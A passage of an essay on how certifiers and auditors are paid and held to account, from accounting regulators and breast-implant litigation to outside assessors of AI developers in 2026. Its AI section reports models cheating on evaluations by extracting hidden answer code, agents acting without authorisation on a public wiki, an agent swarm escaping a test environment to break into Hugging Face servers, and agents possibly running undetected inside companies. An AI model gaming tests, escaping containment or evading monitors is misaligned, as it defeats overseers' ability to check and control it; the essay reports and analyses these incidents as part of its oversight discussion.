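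The PCAOB does not depend on accounting firms for its income, but it does depend on the SEC. A 2010 Supreme Court decision gave the SEC power to replace board members without cause, and successive SEC chairs overhauled the board in 2017, 2021 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul*. The latest, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC gave the post to Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner (Ho 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). He had spent four decades at the firm, one of the largest the PCAOB inspects.

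The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent. The board had proposed cutting its members' pay by only 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew (2026). In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the budget a first step in returning the board to its core mission. He had also warned of "potentially excessive burdens" on audit firms.

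*A New Day at the PCAOB*, by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, predicts looser enforcement and a less adversarial relationship with auditors. In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The number of cases those units bring will be better evidence of the board's intentions than the decision to create them.

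A change in what inspectors look at may matter more. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved amendments to the rules on accounting firms' quality control on 2 November, and that Logothetis plans to look less at individual files and more at firms' quality-control systems. A good system can prevent many bad audits, and checking one may cost less than reopening hundreds of files. But an inspector who examines the system has not redone the audits. Sarbanes-Oxley also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year, so the public may learn less from the new inspections than from the old.

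### Accreditation and carbon credits

Private accreditation bodies usually live on fees from the certifiers they approve, so they have the same conflict of interest as certifiers paid by their clients. An accreditor that strikes off a large certifier loses that certifier's fees. It may lose them just by being strict if the certifier can get approval from another body.

Carbon credits are an extreme case because everyone involved in the sale can gain from generous auditing, and the loss falls on people affected by climate change, who have no part in the sale. A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. The project's developer chooses and pays an auditor from a list of approved firms, and the auditor pays a body that accredits it. Verra, which runs the largest programme for voluntary credits, charges a fee for each credit it issues.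 Buyers want cheap credits that they can set against their own emissions.

The measurements are also hard to repeat. Suppose a forest owner says that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares without the project, when they would have cleared only 200. The owner then earns four-fifths of the credits for protecting trees that nobody was going to cut. An auditor can count the standing trees but can't observe how many would have been cut without the project, and a second auditor sent to check the first has the same difficulty.

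In *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets* (2025), the legal scholars Giles and Coglianese point out that auditors approved projects that researchers later found had received far too many credits. They doubt that more auditing will help while developers choose and pay the auditors. This evidence shows that accreditation did not stop serious errors, but not how common those errors are. Projects need an auditor's approval to receive credits, so a sample of over-credited projects leaves out every bad project that an auditor refused.

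The bodies that have acted against carbon auditing failures have often been ones that didn't depend on auditors for their income. Between 2008 and 2010, the United Nations board that ran an earlier carbon-credit programme temporarily suspended three of the largest auditors (DNV, SGS and TÜV SÜD, which later certified the dam at Brumadinho). The board accredited the auditors itself, but its income came mostly from charges on projects and credits, so it could punish an auditor without losing an important customer. It still earned more when more credits were issued. In 2024 Verra rejected 37 rice-farming projects in China after its own review found failings in work that auditors had approved.

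An accreditor could more easily be strict if it were funded by a levy on every certificate, at a rate that did not depend on the certifier. It would also need to repeat some inspections, as the American government does with accredited hospitals. An accreditor that only reviewed the certifier's paperwork would not have learned which doors were locked at Ali Enterprises.

### What the courts said about TÜV Rheinland

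Legal liability makes a certifier pay people it has harmed, even if it keeps its clients. The longest test of this concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

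In its application, PIP said it filled the implants with a medical gel from an American supplier, Nusil. From October 2002 PIP also used a cheap industrial gel of its own. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its insurance covered only €3 million, about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women therefore needed someone else to sue, and TÜV Rheinland could afford to pay.

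French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. One court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in July 2015, and hundreds of women had to pay back their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered the company to pay 20,000 other women €3,000 each as an advance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld liability in February 2021, admitting the claims of 13,456 people and rejecting those of 6,205 as inadmissible (Cour d'appel, 2021). A Paris court also found a breach that May, but only from September 2006 onward. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer said this contradicted a judgment from Versailles four months earlier, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

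The EU's highest court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there are signs that a device may not comply with the rules, the body must take all the steps needed to find out. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied that standard in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) and upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty.

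PIP's purchase records showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year of the type that should have contained it. PIP removed purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but did not falsify the Nusil figures, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department. PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew that an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed that something was wrong.

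TÜV Rheinland replied that matching gel to implants was complicated, because PIP bought many materials for several products and might have had stocks left over. This is a reasonable excuse for missing a small shortfall, but not a year without a single order. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not test the implants, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. Both points are true, but PIP's procedures could look sound on paper while the implants contained the wrong gel. An accounting regulator that relies mainly on firms' quality systems could make the same mistake.

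The Cour de cassation did not settle who should receive compensation and sent the cases to Lyon for another hearing. It faulted the court in Aix for holding TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001 on, because the fraud began in late 2002 and auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In a companion ruling, it also faulted an appeal court for starting the duty only in September 2006. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable if the facts called for an inspection that could have revealed the defect.

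On 29 January 2026, the court in Toulon awarded final compensation to 371 women, most of them British. Their lawyer said the amounts ranged from €6,000 to €47,000 each and expected more such decisions over the next two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

That was 21 years after the audit at which TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the missing gel. If a certifier values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, a euro of damages due in 21 years is worth about 11 cents to it today, and a euro advanced after 12 years is worth about 28 cents. Where courts act quickly, much smaller damages may be enough to deter carelessness, but the women with PIP implants had to bear most of the delay and uncertainty.

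A certifier that must act on warning signs may also prefer not to look for any. The French courts could hold TÜV Rheinland responsible partly because its auditors admitted checking the purchasing department. A rule can prevent this by specifying which records an auditor must compare and when it must visit unannounced. EU law now requires a surprise audit of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one such audit would have taken place during that time.

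### Fire insurers and kosher agencies

After a boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first TÜV, an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie. If its inspectors passed a dangerous boiler, the association could have to pay for the damage.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of a similar interest in the United States. Fire insurers backed the laboratory from its start in 1894 because they paid for the fires that faulty electrical equipment caused. Suppose insurers cover 100,000 shops that each use a heater, and the heaters start a fire in one shop in 1,000 each year. At $20,000 a fire, the insurers lose $2 million a year. A test that prevents half the fires is worth up to $1 million a year to them, but they save nothing when it certifies a bad heater.

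The insurers supported UL jointly, which avoided the free-rider problem. Manufacturers' fees later covered its costs, but insurers kept sponsoring it for decades. Insurers could charge more for buildings with unapproved equipment, which gave manufacturers a reason to have their products tested. According to Barnett, UL had developed more than 1,300 safety standards by 2009, and its mark went on 20 billion items that year. These figures show that the mark was widely used but don't measure its accuracy.

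Because UL's fees came mainly from clients, the important change was to give the people who would pay for fire losses a say in the testing. That link can weaken when a certifier's ownership changes. UL began operating as a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2024. Barnett reports that almost all the leading certifiers in finance gave up nonprofit, mutual or partnership forms in the years before the 2008 crisis, though he does not claim that this caused it.

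Insurers may also raise premiums instead of demanding safer equipment. They care only about losses they insure, so they have no reason to protect people whose injuries cost them little. An insurer that covered only the building at Ali Enterprises would have wanted a fire alarm but might not have cared whether workers could open the doors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers reward AI developers for independent assessments, but acknowledge that AI risks are harder to insure.

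Kosher certification, which covers compliance with Jewish dietary law, works even though food companies pay for it. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Lytton describes how private agencies overcame widespread fraud in the American market. He credits this partly to a committed group of customers who care a great deal about reliability and share news of mistakes.

The agencies also depend on each other. An agency that certifies a biscuit has to rely on other agencies' certificates for the flavouring, fat and emulsifier in it, so its own certificate may be wrong if one of those agencies is careless. Suppose a flavouring company sells to 50 factories, and the agencies that certify 40 of them stop accepting certificates from its certifier. The company then has to change certifier or lose most of its customers. Choosing the easiest agency can therefore cost a client far more than it saves, which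 reverses the usual pressure towards leniency.

Companies pay the agency rather than the inspector who visits their factory. Many inspectors and customers also share religious commitments that a regulator cannot create. But other industries could copy the certifiers' dependence on one another by letting certifiers of finished goods reject certificates for parts. A regulator would have to watch for established certifiers rejecting a cheaper rival's certificates just to keep it out of the market.

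### The Bangladesh Accord

When Rana Plaza collapsed in April 2013, its factories had already gone through ordinary social audits, including TÜV Rheinland's audit of Phantom Apparel. Buyers had paid for many such audits in Bangladesh, so the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed the next month, had to change more than who paid for them.

More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, including KiK, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Each brand paid according to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year. The money funded a joint body that hired the engineers, so no brand or factory chose its own inspector. Brands and unions had equal votes on the body's steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The Accord published its inspection reports with the factory's name, the hazards found and the repairs due.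 By October 2014 it had found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories, an average of over 70 per factory.

A factory that refused to make repairs risked losing every brand in the programme at once. Suppose repairs cost $300,000, and each of five brands brings a factory $100,000 in profit a year. Losing all five would cost the factory $500,000 that year, more than the repairs, while losing one would cost it only $100,000. Factories generally had to pay for the repairs, but brands promised to agree terms with their suppliers that made them affordable.

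The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. In 2016 they brought two cases in The Hague, accusing brands of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The workers who would die in a collapse did not pay for the inspections, but their unions could see the results and make brands act on them. The women with PIP implants had no such power until after they were harmed.

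By the Accord's own count, factories had by 2020 repaired about 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many missed their deadlines, sometimes by years. This repair rate is still much stronger evidence than a high pass rate, because the engineers returned to check the repairs and anyone could read which repairs remained unfinished.

It is harder to say which part of the Accord mattered most. A rival programme for North American retailers such as Walmart and Gap did not give unions an equal share of control or a comparable right to arbitration, yet when it closed in 2018 it also reported that its factories had completed over 90 per cent of their repairs. The two programmes shared some factories, so the Accord's work may have raised the rival's figures. Engineers, published reports and the threat of lost orders may also have been enough to get most of the repairs done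 without arbitration.

The Accord also depended on permission to operate. After pressure from the government, factory owners and the courts, it handed its work in Bangladesh to a new local body in June 2020. Factory owners, whose buildings this body inspects, now share control of it with brands and unions.

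## How outside assessors of AI developers are paid, admitted and allowed to publish

Outside assessors, the organisations that evaluate AI developers' models and safety practices, need permission from the developers themselves, whereas the Bangladesh Accord needed the government's permission to keep inspecting factories. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may examine their unreleased systems and negotiate what the assessors can publish. Both companies promised much more openness in September 2026, but Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its promise.

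### Why users cannot judge a developer's safety practice

Someone who uses an AI model to write software soon learns whether the software works, but even after years of use, she can't tell whether the developer's training rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, or whether anyone monitors the copies of it used inside the company. A developer's safety practices are therefore a credence attribute, like the state of a factory's fire exits.

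Testing the finished model only partly solves this problem. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust.

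METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents itself. A later model that misbehaves much less may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary pre-release tests could give the same results in both cases, so METR argued that an assessor needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to distinguish between them.

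Outsiders sometimes find misconduct without any access to the company. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for unauthorised activity by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They found two months of activity on a public wiki, apparently by OpenAI's agents. TNW reported that the incident dated from May and that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public. Such searches can take months to find something, and they cannot reveal what stays inside the company.

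### METR's terms before September

METR disclosed in a note on its independence, attached to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

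METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the note can reassure readers only about the report they are reading. If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might never have learned of it.

METR had looser terms in an earlier pilot, which produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. The companies had the right to approve the release of their own non-public information, but not the report itself. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

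However, any company could leave the pilot before giving that approval, and METR would not tell the public. This makes something like ratings shopping possible. Suppose ten developers take part and four have serious weaknesses. If two of those four leave quietly after seeing the assessor's findings, the report will show serious weaknesses at two of eight developers (25 per cent), when the true share is 40 per cent. An assessor can prevent this by naming every participant before the assessment starts.

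In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers, as the magazine Mother Jones noted.

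OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

The same two nonprofits tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses they found in safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The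 Accord's engineers in Bangladesh, by contrast, went back to check the repairs.

An assessor can also inform readers by declining to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, keeps a public list of its assessments. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Without that entry, a reader might have assumed that nobody had asked Apollo to assess the model, though declining isn't the same as finding that the model failed.

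### What the developers promised in September

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also bring in outside evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

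Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Independent evaluation was one of four safety measures in the one-page document. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how evaluators should carry out reviews. A company could apparently comply by choosing a friendly assessor, giving it one narrow question and keeping most of the answer private.

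The evaluators published a letter calling for firmer terms: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Reuters reported that the developers then tried to keep more control than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of the two people said that by 8 October the talks with Anthropic seemed to have progressed.

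Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. In the monitoring pilot that summer, however, METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

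The developers also worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Fear of leaks is reasonable, as METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. But precautions can also weaken an assessor. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, not just individuals, each assessor would depend on a single developer for embedded access.

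### What Anthropic has arranged since

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, working mainly from documents. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could use this evidence to check Anthropic's reasoning, but it depended on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer the questions.

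On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR staff members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

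METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (their basic design). NDTV reports that it cannot, while UA.News lists these as categories that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because an assessor can take account of evidence it has seen but cannot publish. For example, a model designed to reason without writing its thoughts down would be harder to monitor, and an assessor that could not see the design might miss this.

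Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away after a harsh report, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no regulator requires it to let METR stay.

Anthropic's other arrangements are more limited. It is building three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture,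 and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

The tiers let Anthropic see whether a new evaluator can keep secrets before trusting it with more. They also give the evaluator a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has something to gain if Anthropic likes the result. In New York, the newest garages responded most to competition for customers, and a new evaluator hoping for promotion is in a similar position. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by announcing in advance that promotion depends on how an evaluator handles confidential information, not on what it finds.

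Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. This sensible rule is harder to apply to a consulting firm than to a small nonprofit. To judge Faculty's independence, readers of its reports need to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November for what it called a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge of 12 September.

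The table sets out the assessors' terms. Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful results.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
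| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Payment or credits | Not reported | No fee, under METR's general policy | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contact with staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Embedded with OpenAI's researchers |
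| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | Findings, with redactions, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of incidents inside the company. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

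Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. Its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI improve its models. That work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as an independent check. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an assessor whose owners might sell to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

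### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo must also report which questions it could not assess.

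OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. These terms are better than giving OpenAI a general right to approve what Apollo publishes. But the rule depends on OpenAI's motive, and a finding can be both embarrassing and sensitive. For example, if a monitor misses a certain kind of command, the details would make OpenAI look bad and also help people evade the monitor. OpenAI could then ask for the redaction in good faith, and readers would have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

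The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish the fact if it finds one. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to formally attest to the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

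Such a rule is reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an assessor should not print rumours. But it also keeps a problem known only from conversation private unless OpenAI chooses to confirm it. Readers can still learn something if Apollo reports how many attestations it asked for and how many OpenAI declined. Suppose 20 of 100 employee statements point to a serious problem, and OpenAI declines to attest to 10 of those 20 and to 8 of the other 80. Then 10 of the 18 declined statements (56 per cent) point to a serious problem, compared with 20 per cent of all the statements.

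### Whether this counts as employee-level access

Critics argue that the November agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can use OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other, and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

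An assessor that can ask only for material it already knows about will tend to confirm or reject known concerns, while one that can read messages and talk to anyone may find a problem it had not thought to look for. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most basic question for an auditor.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. No law or agreed standard fixes how much access an assessor should get, but Altman had set one himself by promising employee-like access, and Anthropic had put something close to it into practice a month earlier. OpenAI had also contributed to the guidance in this field with *A shared playbook for trustworthy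 third party evaluations* (2026).

A better defence of the agreements is that narrow assessments can go deeper. METR and Redwood had more material on the Hugging Face attack than they could read in six days, and wider access would have made this worse. A team that spends four months on four specific claims may learn more than one that has access to everything but too little time to examine it. This justifies starting with a narrow scope, but it doesn't justify restricting what employees can tell the assessors, because open conversations with employees would help a small team decide where to look.

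### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also took part in that investigation.

In a post that appears in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Scripps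 News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three researchers said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports her account that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

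OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had set out in their letter. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

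The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and companies often keep such matters private to protect themselves and the people involved. But the dismissals can make assessors' work harder whoever is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to METR, and does not know what he did wrong, may decide to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without discussing the three cases, by publishing rules on what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish those who follow them.

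Balesni later criticised the talks that led to the November agreements. He wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

### Who pays, and what an unpaid assessor can lose

METR does not accept compensation for assessing risks from AI systems. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. On 14 August 2026, it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months. That is about a fifth of the PCAOB's 2026 budget, though donors may pay out their commitments over several years.

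OpenAI does pay some assessors. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's approach to outside testing. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, assessors receive either funding or subsidised computing, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. Like the flat fee in Gujarat, this removes the direct reward for a favourable report. But OpenAI decides whom to invite back, whereas auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random.

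An assessor that refuses payment from AI developers still depends on them for access to unreleased models and internal records. Without that access it has little to assess, however well its donors fund it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The earlier rule for a certifier that depends on a few clients also applies to access. Suppose an assessor divides its work equally among four developers, and any developer it criticises harshly will shut it out. It would lose a quarter of its future work by writing a harsh report, and all of it if it softened the report and somebody found out. An assessor that cared only about continuing its work would therefore be honest if the chance of exposure was above 25 per cent. Few outsiders can see what an assessor left out of a report, so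 the real chance may be much lower. At 5 per cent, the assessor would have to divide its work equally among more than 20 developers before it had reason to be honest, and there are far fewer than that at the frontier of AI.

The assumption is too harsh on groups like METR, whose staff presumably took the job because they worry about AI risks. A developer that shut out an assessor after a critical report would also draw attention to the criticism. Yet METR's accounts show that access influences its decisions. In its pilot with the four developers, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the design, including the option to leave silently, and made it slower to object to redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. In the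 Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood worried when making some drafting and redaction decisions that a harsher approach might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

Each of these decisions is easy to defend, since a careful assessor should leave out weak claims. But if an assessor drops doubtful claims only when they are unflattering to the developer, its reports will favour the developer even if every sentence in them is true.

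## Writing the rules for an AI safety audit

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits. The requirement is part of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

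The act covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Every year the developer must hire an auditor to check that it has complied.

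California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors (CalMatters, 2026). Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Yearly audits from 2028 | State sets criteria for verifiers by 2028 | Auditors of compliance with state law must register from 2029 |
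| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The client, by default | The client, by default |
| Payment by the client | Allowed, but not by result | Allowed at market rates, but not by result | "Reasonable compensation" allowed |
| Who sees the report | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Not specified | The client |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | None | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

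Illinois requires developers' frameworks to cover certain topics but largely lets developers decide what to promise. A developer that promises to test for dangerous capabilities once a year could pass its audit more easily than one that promises to test before every release. Readers therefore have to judge the framework as well as the audit.

### The bill in Congress

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would separate those two judgements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says a licensed verifier would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer follows it.

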